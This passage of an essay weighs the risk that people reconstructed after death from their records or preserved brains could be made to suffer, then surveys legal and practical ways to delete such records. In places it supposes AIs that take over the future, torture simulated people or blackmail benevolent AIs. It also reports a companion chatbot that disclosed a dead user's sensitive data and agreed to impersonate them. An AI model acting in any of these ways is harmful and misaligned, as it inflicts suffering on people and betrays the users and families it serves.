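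With G and H still unknown, much of the disagreement is about how suffering compares with happiness. Story says that all the major views of why death is bad allow for lives so painful that continuing them is worse than death, or at least no better. So people will dispute how large H is, but few will dispute that it is above zero.

To conclude that H is much larger than G, a person has to believe that cruel revivals would last longer than kind ones, or that suffering can be much more intense than happiness. Suppose a miserable year is exactly as bad as a happy year is good. If a good revival means 1,000 happy years and a hostile one lasts 50,000 years, the length of Story's 2022 mind upload, then H is 50 times G. But a computer that can run a miserable mind at 1,000 times normal speed can run a happy one just as fast, and if both lives last 50,000 years, H and G are equal.

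Many people believe that suffering can be more intense than happiness. Imagine a man who would accept one day of torture only in exchange for ten extra years of good life. At that rate, 5,000 days of torture would outweigh 50,000 good years, so a hostile revival lasting less than 14 years would be 50 times as bad as a 1,000-year good revival would be good. If he would accept one extra month instead, the torture would have to last more than 1,600 years to be that bad. The two rates differ by a factor of 120, and it is hard to know which is right. People who have never been tortured may set the rate too low. Someone being tortured might refuse any offer, but perhaps only because severe pain makes it impossible to care about anything later.

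Some philosophers hold that no amount of happiness can make up for the most extreme suffering. On this view, H/G has no upper limit, and any chance of hostile revival makes it worse to be reconstructable, however likely a good revival is. The view has some appeal when the suffering is vivid and the happiness is mild. But it also implies that a person should give up a thousand wonderful years to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of torture. Hardly anyone lives that way, since people accept some chance of an agonising accident even when they drive to the beach.

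### Risk aversion and very small probabilities

A person may also turn down a gamble that would be good on average. Story grants that cryonics may not appeal to people who are highly risk averse. One simple way to represent risk aversion is to give the bad outcome extra weight. If someone weights it five times as heavily as its probability warrants, the threshold in the main example drops from 50 to 10. Philosophers disagree about whether such weighting is rational.

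Risk aversion is an aversion to a wide spread of possible outcomes. If the woman could make herself completely unrecoverable, every outcome would be the same for her. Being reconstructable gives her a much wider range of possible futures, from very good to very bad. An enthusiast might reply that missing a wonderful future is a risk too, but if she were unrecoverable she would be certain to miss it, so it would not add to the spread.

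Other people think h is too small to bother with. In *Can we decrease the risk of worse-than-death outcomes following brain preservation?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter considered the torture of revived copies about as likely as fairy tales coming true. He refused to estimate its probability because he thought that would mean giving in to "Pascal's Mugging". In this thought experiment, a stranger threatens to cause enormous harm unless you hand over your wallet. You barely believe him, but he can always name a harm so large that, if you simply multiply it by its probability, you should pay.

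One response is to ignore any probability below some limit, such as one in 10,000. If g is 5% and h is 0.001%, a person who does this can disregard hostile revival and keep her records. But the result depends on how she divides up the possibilities. Suppose hostile revival could happen in 100 different ways, each with a chance of one in 100,000. She would ignore each one separately, but together they come to one in 1,000, which is above her limit. She would also have to apply the limit to good revival, and many sceptics would put g below it.

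Story's own practice seems better. He dismisses the vengeful owners of a simulation because we have no evidence for them, and he takes the cruel researchers seriously because people have behaved that way before. This separates the cases by evidence rather than by the size of the harm, although it doesn't establish how likely the cruel researchers are. Scenarios of hostile revival often combine the largest imaginable H with the weakest evidence for h, so the product of the two is unreliable.

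### Would an advanced society be humane?

Many people who want to be revived expect g to be much larger than h because they expect the future to be kind. In *You Only Live Twice*, an essay with the same title as Turchin's paper, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky treats signing up for cryonics as evidence of at least a little hope in the future, and notes that things were worse in the Middle Ages. If societies tend to become more humane as they become more capable, those able to revive the dead should be among the most humane.

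Story says the risk of suffering may make it worse to be reconstructable, but nobody can know whether it does. He adds that even a kind society could create a trap by accident. The people who run a virtual world might sensibly ban suicide to protect its residents, but the ban might greatly harm revived people from our time, who would be very different from the other residents.

Scientifically advanced societies can still be cruel, and Germany was one of the most advanced in the world when the Nazis took power in 1933. If an AI acts on its own values, the moral progress of human societies may also be a poor guide to how it will treat anyone.

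Still, even an uncertain hope can change the result. In the main example, good revivals are 50 times as likely as hostile ones. If the humane trend makes them 5,000 times as likely, being lost is better only if H exceeds 5,000 times G, and only people with strong views about suffering or risk would still prefer it. Someone who expects an AI with no concern for people to take control of the future may instead think hostile revival is more likely than good revival, and then being lost can be better even if H is smaller than G.

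### Does the worry count against all life extension?

AndyMcKenzie, in *All of AndyMcKenzie's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that futures of terrible suffering are possible. But he thinks that people who raise this risk as an objection to brain preservation are mostly making "a generalized argument against life extension, medicine, pronatalism". He asks whether they would also object to malaria drugs, since those too keep people alive for whatever comes next. He also asks why an AI that wanted to upload and torture people would pick only the preserved dead and not the living.

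Another user, Frank_R, replied that a war or an AI uprising might kill most people in ways that make uploading them impossible, but leave the brain banks intact. He added that a dead person can do nothing to stop a malevolent agent from uploading their mind. His "very subjective" estimates were a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction and a 1% chance of an s-risk or something like it. Even if the 1% is right, it is not an estimate of h, because an AI could cause suffering on that scale without reviving anybody. When AndyMcKenzie pressed him on this, Frank_R admitted that he did not know how to resolve the tension between his fear and his support for life extension.

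Different odds largely explain how someone could accept life-saving medicine but refuse to be reconstructable. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a malaria drug gives a woman a 95% chance of another year worth living and a one-in-a-million chance that the year leads to extreme and inescapable suffering. The drug would be a bad choice only if the suffering were 950,000 times as bad as the year is good. In the main example of revival, the threshold was only 50. If she thinks extreme suffering is a thousand times as bad as a good year or a good revival is good, she can therefore take the drug and still prefer not to be reconstructable. Friends, doctors and courts may also protect a living patient, while a reconstructed one might have nobody.

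AndyMcKenzie's reply is much stronger against people who hold that no happiness can outweigh extreme suffering. They cannot accept even a one-in-a-million chance of such suffering in exchange for a good year, so their principle would also count against the drug. Most people would take this as evidence that the principle is wrong. He is also right that living people are exposed to such suffering. Story's present-day examples of traps, illness and torture, happen to living people, while hostile revival has never happened to anyone.

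### No reason to die sooner

The risk of hostile revival gives nobody a reason to die sooner, because death doesn't erase records. A person's messages remain on their phone and on other people's, companies keep the data they have collected, and friends still remember them. A shorter life also wouldn't leave a builder with much less to work from. Park's shortened interviews worked nearly as well as the full ones, and most adults have already left far more material than that.

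Only a living person can delete an account, write an instruction about what should happen to her records, or campaign for controls on the technology. She can also change her mind as she learns more. The fear of hostile revival rests on guesses about a technology that does not exist, and new evidence could make such revival look much less likely, or impossible.

Some people become distressed when they think about this risk. If that leads to thoughts of suicide, the urgent danger is the distress itself, which is treatable. The person should talk to a doctor, a crisis line or someone they trust straight away.

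## Why would a hostile agent revive a particular dead person?

In the formula above, h covers hostile revival for any reason, but deleting records works far better against some motives than others. An enemy who wants revenge on one woman has no reason to revive a stranger, while an experimenter who needs a human mind may not care whose it is.

The evidence about motives comes from how people have treated one another, and the rest is guesswork. *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann 2018, Center for Reducing Suffering) distinguishes suffering that agents cause on purpose from suffering that is a side effect of pursuing other goals. Side effects may be the more likely danger for revived people. In *Survey*, a forum thread that collected plausible ways for cryonics to go wrong, its author, Academian, guessed that a well-meaning scientist who botches a long series of revival attempts is 10, and perhaps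 100, times as likely as a rich sadist.

### Which motives need a particular person

| Motive | Whom the agent needs | What it can do if one woman's traces are gone |
|---|---|---|
| Revenge | The person it blames | Give up, or turn on people close to her |
| Punishment for past conduct | Someone it holds guilty, perhaps anyone of her generation | Punish another member of that generation |
| Threats | Someone the threatened party cares about | Threaten someone else they care about |
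| Study of the past | Someone from her period, or a famous individual | Study someone else from the period |
| Cruelty for its own sake | Any mind that can suffer | Use another mind |
| Indifferent experiments or forced labour | Any mind that suits the task | Use another mind |

Revenge on a reconstruction makes sense only if the reconstruction is the same person as the one who died. Philosophers dispute whether it would be, but an enemy who believes so could still seek revenge, even if the dead person had been sure that no reconstruction could be them. Few people have enemies who would pursue them after death, so this motive mainly concerns the powerful and the notorious.

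Punishment could be a motive for reviving a wider range of people. One contributor to Academian's thread imagined a future court that tries the revived for things that were legal in their own time, such as eating meat, and uses their memories as evidence. That could work with a preserved brain, but it makes little sense with a reconstruction from records, because memories inferred from someone's emails add no evidence beyond the emails themselves. Another contributor imagined a zoo for the generation that nearly ruined the planet, for which any member of that generation would be suitable. A sceptic replied that the zoo depends on too many unlikely things at once, including future people who blame individuals for when they were born.

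In *Back to the Future*, Turchin also mentions Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future AI punishes people who failed to help create it. Such a threat would be meant to influence people now, and as far as he knows, nobody has given in to it. Once the AI existed, carrying out the punishment could not change what anyone had done.

In other threats, the choice of victim depends on whom the agent wants to influence. Baumann suggests that agents in an escalating war might threaten to bring about the worst outcomes they can to make the other side yield. Turchin imagines an AI with no interest in people that threatens to torture simulated humans unless a benevolent AI hands over its resources. If the benevolent AI cares about everyone, the blackmailer can threaten anyone and does not need a particular woman's records. It would need her to blackmail her grieving son, though an imitation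 bot might be enough if he believed the threat. In that case, deleting her records would protect him more than it protects her.

A historian who wants to know how people talked in the 2020s could use almost anyone who was alive then, and only famous people would be hard to replace. A cruel agent can be even less selective. The forum post *Understanding Sadism* points out that some sadistic offenders choose total strangers. Experimenters may take whoever is easiest to get. Academian's thread includes a future in which laws protect living people from experiments but fail to cover old frozen brains. A commenter there added that for many purposes one emulation, a brain copied into software, would be as good as another.

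### Are new minds cheaper than old ones?

An agent that can use any mind will presumably use whichever is easiest to obtain. Several people on the forum LessWrong have argued that this would rarely be a dead person's. In *Recreational Cryonics*, topynate (2014) suggested that an AI might simulate humans as a kind of play. A commenter called lmm replied that creating a mind from nothing would be easier for the AI than doing the physical work of reviving a frozen one.

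The argument is at least as strong for reconstruction from records. A builder would need a general model of human minds in either case:

Cost of reconstructing her = general model + finding her traces + fitting the model to them

Cost of a new mind = general model + choosing the details at random

Choosing a person's details at random takes almost no effort. Better technology may make recovering a particular dead person's details less difficult, but it's hard to see how it could make that easier than choosing them at random.

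Preserved brains may be an exception. A civilisation might learn to scan a brain and run the copy long before it understood minds well enough to design one. Existing brains would then be the only source of minds to run, and a frozen brain might be easier to obtain than a living volunteer's. Academian's sadist turns to cryonics patients for this reason.

The difference in resources also matters less if both options need very few. topynate imagines an AI that runs every thought experiment people have ever recorded, many of which involve human suffering. Running 1,000 ideas from each of 10 billion people, at 10³⁰ computing operations per idea, would take 10⁴³ operations. topynate puts the physical limit for a one-kilogram computer at about 10⁵⁰ operations a second. A 10,000-tonne computer could therefore run them all in one second, even if each kilogram worked 100 trillion times more slowly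 than that limit. An agent with that computer would hardly notice the extra resources needed to use real people.

Even if reviving the dead took few resources, an agent would still need a reason to do it. The commenter topynate suggested that no agent knows in advance which inquiries will be useful, so any rational agent will devote a few resources to undirected exploration. Another commenter, VAuroch, replied that play makes up for flaws in human thinking that an AI might not have. lmm expected an AI to find copies of itself far more interesting than humans.

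A common view on the forum is that most possible AIs would want people's atoms and have no interest in their minds. A commenter called jmmcd pointed out that the AIs people are likely to build are not a random sample of all possible AIs. An AI built by humans for human purposes is presumably more likely than a random one to have goals that involve humans.

An agent might also reconstruct a particular person without choosing them. Turchin notes that simulating one person's life means simulating parts of the lives of the hundreds or thousands of people they dealt with. Simulating all of humanity would therefore take fewer resources per person. A hostile agent that owned such a simulation would have access to everyone in it.

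### Who suffers instead?

Suppose a hostile agent has enough computing power to run 1,000 minds and picks them at random from the records of 10 billion people. Each person has a one in ten million chance of being picked. If one woman erases every trace of herself, her chance falls to zero, but the agent still runs 1,000 minds from the remaining records, so the total amount of suffering stays the same.

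If she only wants to protect herself, that is still a success. Someone who wants to minimise total suffering also has to ask how likely the agent is to replace her. Call that probability r, and assume that the replacement would suffer as much as she would have:

Fall in expected number of victims = fall in her own risk × (1 − r)

The value of r is close to 0 for an avenger who wants only her and close to 1 for an experimenter who wants any human mind. Suppose her risk is 0.1%, as in the main example above, with a tenth of it from agents who want only her and the rest from agents who would certainly revive someone else instead. Complete deletion then lowers her risk to zero but lowers the expected number of victims by only 0.0001.

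Similarly, nobody thinks it wrong to lock a bicycle, but doing so doesn't reduce crime if the thief just takes the next one.

Whether another victim replaces a deleted person also depends on what limits the agent. If the limit is computing power, deleting one person's records frees capacity for another victim. If the agent revives everyone it has records of and still has capacity to spare, the deletion may reduce the number of victims by one. Turchin expects that his simulation of all humanity would include people who left almost no traces either as non-player characters, like the scripted extras in a video game, or as randomly generated minds. Deleting the woman's records would prevent some suffering if a scripted extra with no experiences replaced her, but a randomly generated mind could suffer in her place.

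Mass deletion could deter some agents who need someone from a particular period. If one woman deletes her records, such an agent still has billions of alternatives, but if everyone deleted theirs, it might have none. Deletion by most people but not all could increase the danger for the rest, because their records would be rarer and more valuable to researchers, as with the few preserved people in Story's example.

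Mass deletion would achieve much less against an agent that would accept any mind than against one that wants a particular person, because the first agent could make a new mind. To prevent that, people would have to destroy everything from which an agent could learn what human minds are like, and the agent could still learn from living people.

Mass deletion would also do more to prevent kind revivals than cruel ones, because a sadist might accept a substitute for a particular dead person, but a daughter who wants her mother back won't. Critics have asked Turchin why anyone should resurrect the dead when it would be cheaper to create new, happy people. He answers that people have bonds with particular parents, children and friends, and that societies care for the terminally ill even though having healthy children would cost less.

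Turchin argues that deleting personal data might not even protect the person who deletes it. A hostile AI could generate random files, check which of them describe minds, and use those. If every possible outcome happens in some branch of a quantum multiverse, the AI will generate a file that describes that person's mind in at least one branch.

But Turchin himself suggests that a mind might take 10¹⁵ bytes to describe, so the chance that any one file matches hers exactly is less than 1 in 2 to the power of 10¹⁵. An AI with her records can copy her deliberately, but without them it has to spread its efforts over every possible mind, so her share of the victims becomes vanishingly small. Deletion would be pointless only if she thinks one copy of her in any branch is as bad as a great many, and then no other precaution would help either.

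### Turchin's plan to outnumber hostile AIs

As an alternative to deletion, Turchin proposes that benevolent AIs outnumber hostile ones and make far more copies of each person. The plan relies on indexical uncertainty, which means not knowing which of several identical people you are. Suppose 100 copies of a man wake up in closed boxes, 99 red on the outside and one green. None can see the outside of his box, so each should be 99% confident that it is red.

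Suppose a hostile AI is making a woman suffer in a universe that nobody else can reach. A benevolent AI in another universe creates 1,000 copies of her next moment, with all her memories but without the pain. She now has 1,001 continuations, and according to Turchin, her chance of finding herself in one of the good ones is 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. The benevolent AI then gives each copy a happy life. Even if it makes only one copy at each step, her chance of still being with the hostile AI halves every time, and after ten steps it is 1 in 1,024.

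The benevolent AI can't find out who is suffering in another universe, so it would have to do this for every possible person. Turchin suggests that many such AIs could divide the work, with each choosing its share at random.

The plan depends on several large assumptions. Every possible universe must exist, and hostile AIs must be so rare that benevolent ones have something like a million times their resources. A person's chance of finding herself in a place must depend on how many copies of her are there. A moment must also count as her next one whenever it includes the right memories, even if nothing in her own universe caused it.

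Turchin argues that people who fear hostile revival already accept that a copy of them would be them, because otherwise no AI could bring them back to suffer. But someone can fear revival without accepting everything the rescue plan assumes about identity. A woman might think that a reconstruction would be her because her own records shaped it, but deny that a mind generated at random in another universe could be her. She would then have reason to fear the hostile AI but not to expect a rescue.

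Turchin calls the idea "controversial" and says that it needs patching to avoid adding to suffering. In his original forum post, *Curing past sufferings and preventing s-risks via indexical uncertainty*, the benevolent AI copied the moment of agony and relieved the pain afterwards. He estimated that this would multiply total suffering by 1,000. After readers objected, he changed the plan so that the copies begin at the next moment, when the pain has stopped.

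The change doesn't help the woman in the hostile AI's simulation, whose next moment is just as painful. Critics of the post called the plan "an algorithmic trick without ethical value" and asked why an AI shouldn't simply create people with happy lives. Turchin replied that sudden relief from agony would itself be a great happiness, and that hostile AIs might be deterred if they knew they would lose. One response was that hostile AIs could have too many different goals for any general strategy to deter them.

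Turchin lists other problems. A hostile AI could pick one person at random and use a whole universe's resources to make copies of her, and the benevolent AIs would not know whom to save. Winning could take almost all of the benevolent AIs' resources, leaving little for creating happier people and perhaps preventing alien civilisations from ever arising. An AI that made a mistake in carrying out the plan could cause the suffering it was trying to cure. Turchin says he does not advocate exactly this method and would leave the decision to a superintelligent AI that had proved its benevolence.

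He advises people to invest in creating benevolent AI instead of destroying their digital footprints. Investing in benevolent AI makes sense even if there is no multiverse, because fewer hostile AIs would mean fewer victims, whoever they might have been.

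## What can a person or their estate delete?

People who want to leave less data behind, despite Turchin's advice to leave digital footprints alone, can start by deleting records that only they control. To delete the rest, they need help from companies and, after death, from executors and relatives.

| Means | What it removes | Who has to comply | Time | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not creating a record | The record itself | Nobody else | None | Whatever other people record |
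| Deleting one's own copies | Letters, files, old phones | Nobody else | Hours to months | Copies that others hold |
| Closing accounts | The company's working copy | The company, under its own terms | Often about 30 days | Messages in other people's accounts |
| Legal erasure request (EU) | Data an organisation holds | Most organisations, with exceptions | One to three months | Exempt data and private individuals' copies |
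| Data-broker deletion (California) | Data brokers gathered indirectly | Registered brokers | Up to 90 days | Public records and data the person gave directly |
| Instructions to executors | Whatever the executor can reach | The executor, and companies in part | Months or years | Everything outside the estate's control |

### Letters, drives and bonfires

The most reliable method is not to create a record, because then there is nothing to copy. A woman can talk to her sister about their father's illness on a walk instead of by email, or set a messaging app to erase their messages from both phones after a day. Her sister can still photograph the screen or write about the conversation in a diary. This method doesn't affect records that already exist and, like partial deletion, it hides particular secrets better than it hides temperament.

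A person can burn letters and wipe old phones without anyone's permission. Ordinary deletion often only marks the space on a disk as free, and the contents stay there until new data overwrite them. If she encrypts a drive from the start and later destroys the key, nobody can read the drive unless someone breaks the encryption.

Charles Dickens tried to destroy his correspondence in 1860. *What the Dickens* (Schafer, Briggs and colleagues, 2023) recounts that he burned twenty years of letters in a field at his home while his children carried them out in baskets and argued for keeping some. He had recently separated from his wife, and gossip linked the separation to a young woman, Nelly Ternan. Schafer and colleagues suspect that no single letter identified her, and that Dickens more likely burned them all because he feared that small details across many letters would together do so.

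But these were letters that other people had written to him, and the letters he had written were in other people's houses. He asked relatives to destroy theirs, but ten years after his death his daughter and his sister-in-law published two volumes of his letters. The modern scholarly edition contains more than 14,000. Ternan's name came out within a few years of his death anyway. The letters Dickens wrote are also more useful than the ones he burned to anyone who wants to imitate him, because they show how he thought and wrote. Someone who empties their email account today has the same problem if their sent messages remain in hundreds of other inboxes.

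The novelist Terry Pratchett, who died in 2015, had more success with a smaller aim, which was to keep his unfinished books from being published. In 2017 Rob Wilkins, who managed his estate, had a vintage steamroller run over the hard drive that held them. The drive survived better than expected, so a stone crusher was used to destroy it. As far as anyone knows, no other copy existed, and the one person in control of the drive wanted to do what Pratchett had asked. Destroying the drive did not make Pratchett himself harder to imitate, because readers own copies of more than 40 of his Discworld novels.

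### Companies and European law

Closing an account usually takes a few minutes, but the company may take weeks to erase the data. *Dead Men Tell No Tales* (Van Kempen, Jarin and Georgiou, 2025) compared the policies of AI chatbot companies. OpenAI typically removed deleted chats within 30 days. Anthropic kept them for up to 30 days after deletion, or longer if the law required it. Character.AI gave no clear time limit for data it kept for legal or safety reasons. Deletion may also come too late to stop a company from training a model on the chats.

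In the European Union, a living person can do more than rely on a company's policy. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets her require an organisation to erase data about her if, for example:

- the organisation no longer needs the data for the purpose it collected them for
- she withdraws the consent it relied on, and it has no other legal basis
- she objects, and it has no overriding reason to continue
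- it processed the data unlawfully

The organisation must respond within a month, or within three if the request is complex. If it has made the data public, it must also take reasonable steps to tell others who process the data that the person wants copies and links erased.

The exceptions are broad. An organisation can refuse to erase data it needs for free expression, a legal duty, public health or a legal claim, or where erasure would seriously impair historical or scientific research. A newspaper can therefore usually keep its article about her, and a bank has to keep its transaction records for some years. The GDPR also doesn't apply to purely personal or household activity, so she can't use it to make her ex-husband delete ten years of messages from his phone.

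### California's deletion platform

Data brokers are businesses that collect and sell information about people they have no direct relationship with. Most people don't know which brokers have their data, and finding out may not help. TechInformed reports that 43% of 250 audited brokers made it impossible for people to use all the privacy rights the law required.

California's Delete Act, passed in 2023, replaces hundreds of separate requests to data brokers with one. The state's privacy regulator, CalPrivacy, opened its Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) in January 2026, and brokers had to begin processing requests on August 1. A resident enters her names, email addresses, phone numbers and, if she likes, identifiers for her phone and car. The platform turns each one into a hash, a scrambled code. Brokers hash their own records in the same way and delete the records that match. A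 different email address produces a different hash, so a broker whose only identifier for her is an address she forgot to enter won't find her.

CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026) reports that more than 550,000 people had signed up by the beginning of October, up from 345,000 requests in mid-July (Rosemblat and Andrusov, *Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) Update*, 2026). That is still only about one Californian in 70. The platform covers more than 650 brokers. According to the brokers' own reports, 99% of users had had data deleted by at least one broker, and 70% by 100 or more. CalPrivacy describes these as results for the first three months, but brokers had been processing requests for little more than two.

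Compliance began slowly, with 30% of registered brokers starting to process requests in the first week, according to White's *CalPrivacy discusses DROP enforcement, data broker fee hike*. The National Law Review's *CALPRIVACY REMINDER* says every active broker must complete a full cycle by October 29, 2026, and that from January 2027 brokers will have 30 days to process a request. Independent audits start in 2028. The proposed rules described in Hunton's *CalPrivacy Opens Public Comment Period on Proposed Data Broker Updates* would require auditors to test the deletion systems rather than rely mainly on a company's word.

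Until then, it is hard to know how much data the brokers have deleted. Mondaq's *California Data Broker Developments* lists three penalties from August and September 2026, ranging from $36,400 to $116,490. All three companies had registered late or not at all, and none was penalized for ignoring a deletion request. Registration matters because an unregistered broker never receives the list of people whose data it must delete.

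The duty to delete continues after the first request. According to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Deletion obligations under DROP are here*, a broker that acquires someone's data again must delete it again in the next cycle, and registered brokers cannot sell new information about anyone who has requested deletion.

Even if every broker complied fully, deletion would probably do little to prevent reconstruction. Brokers sell a lot of addresses, phone numbers and job titles, and demographic facts alone barely improved the predictions in Park's experiments. Location and browsing histories may reveal more. But the emails and posts that would help a builder most are largely data that people gave directly to companies, which DROP doesn't cover. To have those deleted, a Californian must ask each company separately under an older law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, which gives the company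 45 days and possibly 45 more.

### The gap at death

*From bones to bytes* (Cunneen, Anand-Finn and colleagues, 2025) compares a gap in data law's protection of the dead to an older gap in the law on grave robbing. It retells the story of a professor in Dublin who, when grave robbers supplied medical schools, told his students that no law could touch them if they took only the body, but that they could be hanged for taking a stocking with it. Recital 27 of the GDPR excludes the dead and leaves each member state to decide whether to protect them. California's privacy law also limits the right to delete to living consumers, according to van Kempen and colleagues.

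National laws within the EU differ widely. Denmark applies the GDPR to a person's data for ten years after death. Spain lets heirs and people close to the dead person request access or deletion, unless that person prohibited it.

France has gone furthest in letting people decide what happens to their data after death. Since 2016, a person there has been able to leave directives, including on whether to keep, erase or pass on their data. Specific directives go to a particular company, which needs the person's explicit consent and can't treat acceptance of its terms of use as consent. General directives cover all of a person's data, and the person can lodge them with a certified third party. The person can also name someone to carry out the directives. Companies can't use their terms of service to take these rights away. Without directives, heirs can have accounts closed and obtain the data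 they need to settle the estate. The law also provided for a national register of general directives, but years later the government had still not issued the decree needed to create it.

A French directive sets out what companies should do with data. A later section covers the separate legal question of whether a person can forbid the reconstruction itself.

Most US states have adopted the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act, a 2015 model law that mainly governs access to digital accounts. If the dead person used a platform's own tool to say who may see the account, that choice normally overrides their will. If they didn't, the will applies, and if the will doesn't cover it either, the company's terms of service generally do. An executor can read emails and messages only if the person consented, though the company may have to supply a log of who wrote to whom. The executor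 can also ask the company to close the account, which it normally has 60 days to do, but the act does not require it to erase everything it holds.

An executor who can't read a dead person's messages can't pick out which ones to delete, so the only options may be to close the whole account or leave it alone. Deciding in advance makes this easier. Google lets users have their account deleted after a set period of inactivity, and Facebook lets them request deletion once someone reports their death. Apple lets a chosen contact download much of the account for up to three years, then deletes it.

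AI companies seem less prepared. When van Kempen and colleagues asked ChatGPT about a dead user's data, it indicated that anyone with access to the account could delete the history without proof of death. This might help an executor, but also a relative who wanted to destroy the record too soon. Replika, a companion app, reported no automatic deletion after death, disclosed sensitive personal information and agreed to impersonate the dead user. These were preliminary tests, and a chatbot's answers may not match what its company would do.

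Data brokers also hold records on the dead. Mondaq's *California Brings First CCPA And Delete Act Enforcement Action Against Data Broker* says one broker allegedly sold data that included whether a person had died. CalPrivacy's *Help with DROP* explains that people can submit a request for someone else if they have that person's permission and verify that person's residency. An executor may struggle to meet those conditions, so a Californian who wants brokers to delete her data is safer asking while she is alive. It is less clear whether brokers must keep deleting new data about her after she dies.

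An executor can delete only the records they can find, whatever the law allows. A list of accounts and devices helps, but putting passwords in the will can expose them, because wills often become public. The executor may have to keep financial records until the estate has paid its taxes and debts, and destroying evidence needed for a court case can be a crime.

### Haneman's right to be dead

In *The Law of Digital Resurrection* (2025), the legal scholar Victoria Haneman argues for a "digital right to be dead", which is a right to delete a dead person's data that someone could use to build a bot of them. The person's estate would have to exercise this right. Haneman prefers it to letting people decide in their wills whether anyone may resurrect them digitally, and she thinks existing law is probably enough to stop unauthorised commercial resurrections.

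The right would let an estate remove the source material before anyone built a bot, rather than having to discover the bot later and prove where it came from. It would also let the estate try to erase an account's contents, whereas American executors can now often only close the account.

But a deletion right would be weakest against the people most likely to build a bot. A son, for example, has his own copies of his mother's messages, and a law that let her executor search his phone and erase them would be very hard to justify. He may also be the executor. If the estate holds the right, heirs who want a bot can choose not to exercise it. Cunneen and colleagues suggest advance data directives and data trustees, which could put someone outside the family in charge. Neither could recover copies that had already left the companies' control.

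### Bodies, samples and genomes

Cremation destroys the brain and usually leaves no usable DNA in the ashes. The brain also decays after burial, but bones and teeth can keep DNA for centuries. In England, a person's wish for cremation does not bind their executor, but many American states let people appoint someone to carry it out.

Tissue may survive in places the family has forgotten. Hospitals often keep biopsy samples for decades, and California has stored dried blood from newborn screening since the 1980s, though people can ask the state to destroy their own sample. Once a laboratory has shared living cells, there may be no one who can destroy them all. Doctors took cells from Henrietta Lacks's tumour in 1951, and researchers around the world still grow them.

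DNA may be one of the hardest traces to erase. The genetic testing company 23andMe had about 15 million customers when it filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, and about 1.9 million of them asked it over the following months to delete their data. Even then, the company keeps a little information to comply with laboratory rules, and deletion can't undo research that has already used someone's DNA. Relatives are a bigger obstacle. Siblings share about half their DNA on average, so a woman's brother can reveal much of her genome by taking a test himself.

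### What deletion costs

Deletion may do the most harm to people who have no wish to reconstruct anyone. For example, a daughter loses her mother's birthday messages, the recording of her mother's laugh, and perhaps a medical history that would have helped her own doctor. She may have had no say in the decision to delete them.

Deletion also deprives historians of evidence. Schafer and colleagues point out that Victorian families kept the letters they received, and that historians now use such letters to study how ordinary people lived. Famous people leave published work and press coverage even if they delete their private records, but those records may be nearly all that most people leave.

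Schafer and colleagues argue that better protection after death could lead people to keep more, because someone who trusts that protection has less reason to destroy everything. Dickens may have destroyed thousands of harmless letters because he had no practical way to pick out the details that exposed Ternan. Tools that helped people find such details would let them delete less. Schafer and colleagues do not conclude that the law should stop people from deleting.

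Deletion also lowers the chance of a welcome revival, and it is permanent. Someone who keeps her records can still destroy them later if she comes to think hostile revival is more likely, but she cannot recover destroyed records if she becomes more hopeful. This is a reason to wait, but only for records she alone controls, because copies held by other people may multiply in the meantime.

She could avoid some of these losses by giving an encrypted archive to someone she trusts and deleting only the companies' copies, as in the earlier example. But the archive would bring together the best evidence of who she was, and if it and its key leaked, a hostile builder would have less work than if she had left her records scattered.

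## What remains after deletion?

Deleting a record removes one copy of it. The information may survive in other copies, and someone may be able to work it out from records about other people.

### One message and its copies

Suppose a woman texts her sister on the night their father dies and describes what he said at the end. Ten years later, she wants to erase the message. She can easily delete it from her own phone. Messaging apps often let people delete a message from the other person's phone too, but usually only within a few hours or days of sending it, so she has to ask her sister, who may treasure the message, to delete her copy.

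Both phones have probably copied the message to a cloud backup. Companies overwrite their backups on a schedule. Google, for example, says deleted data can stay in its backups for up to six months. No such schedule applies to a copy on an old laptop in her sister's attic.

A data broker is unlikely to have the text of the message. But it may have a public record of the death and location records that put both sisters' phones at the same hospital for three nights. Anyone could guess some of the story from those.

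So far, the woman can list everyone she needs to ask. But suppose her sister quoted the message in a public tribute. A web archive copied the page, and an AI company downloaded the archive, trained a model on it and released the model for anyone to download. Taking down the tribute would not remove any of those copies.

| Where the copy is | Who could delete it | Why deletion may fail |
|---|---|---|
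| Her sister's phone and laptop | Her sister | She may want to keep it |
| Cloud backups | The company | A court may order the company to keep them |
| A broker's file | The broker | It holds clues to the story, and can often buy them again |
| A web archive | The archive | It may hide the page without removing it |
| A training set | Every developer that has a copy | Nobody has a full list of them |
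| A trained model | The developer | The model has no separate record to delete |
| Released model weights | Everyone who downloaded them | Nobody knows who they are |

Deletion can fail even when everyone cooperates. If there are n copies, and each independently has a 90% chance of destruction, then

P(no copy survives) = 0.9ⁿ

If each deletion request has a 90% chance of success and the outcomes are independent, the chance of erasing every copy is 35% with ten copies and 4% with 30. In practice the outcomes aren't independent, since one company may erase many copies at once, but a person who wants every copy gone still needs nearly all of the requests to succeed.

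### Storage that nobody can delete from

Some engineers have tried to make deletion impossible. The computer scientist Ross Anderson proposed such a system in *The Eternity Service* in 1996 because he was worried about censorship. The authorities executed William Tyndale for translating the New Testament into English in the 1520s, but printers had already made some 50,000 copies and nobody could collect them all. Electronic documents, by contrast, sat on a few servers, and in 1995 the Church of Scientology used court orders to raid people who published its secret texts online.

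Anderson's simplest design imitates the printed book. A user pays 100 servers around the world to store a file, remembers ten of them at random so that he can check they still have it, and destroys the list of the other 90. If a judge later forces him to erase the file and name the ten, 90 copies survive on servers he can't identify. Once he is out of the judge's reach, he broadcasts a request, and a server sends the file back through a chain of anonymous relays.

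Even a file's owner can't delete it, because an owner with that power could be threatened into using it. In Anderson's plan, a user would pay once, when storing the file, and server owners would receive a fixed sum from that payment every year. Because disks kept getting cheaper, old files would become more profitable to store, giving server owners a reason to move them to new equipment.

Blockchains now have some of these properties. A blockchain is a ledger of which many computers each keep a full copy. Each block of entries includes a hash of the previous block, so changing an old entry would break the link to everything after it, and the other computers would reject the altered version. In 2018 Roman Matzutt and colleagues found more than 1,600 files stored in Bitcoin's blockchain, which mainly records payments. Arweave, a newer network, sells permanent storage for a single fee and, like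 Anderson's proposal, relies on storage getting cheaper.

An angry man could put his ex-wife's private messages on a blockchain for a small fee, and no court could reliably get them removed.

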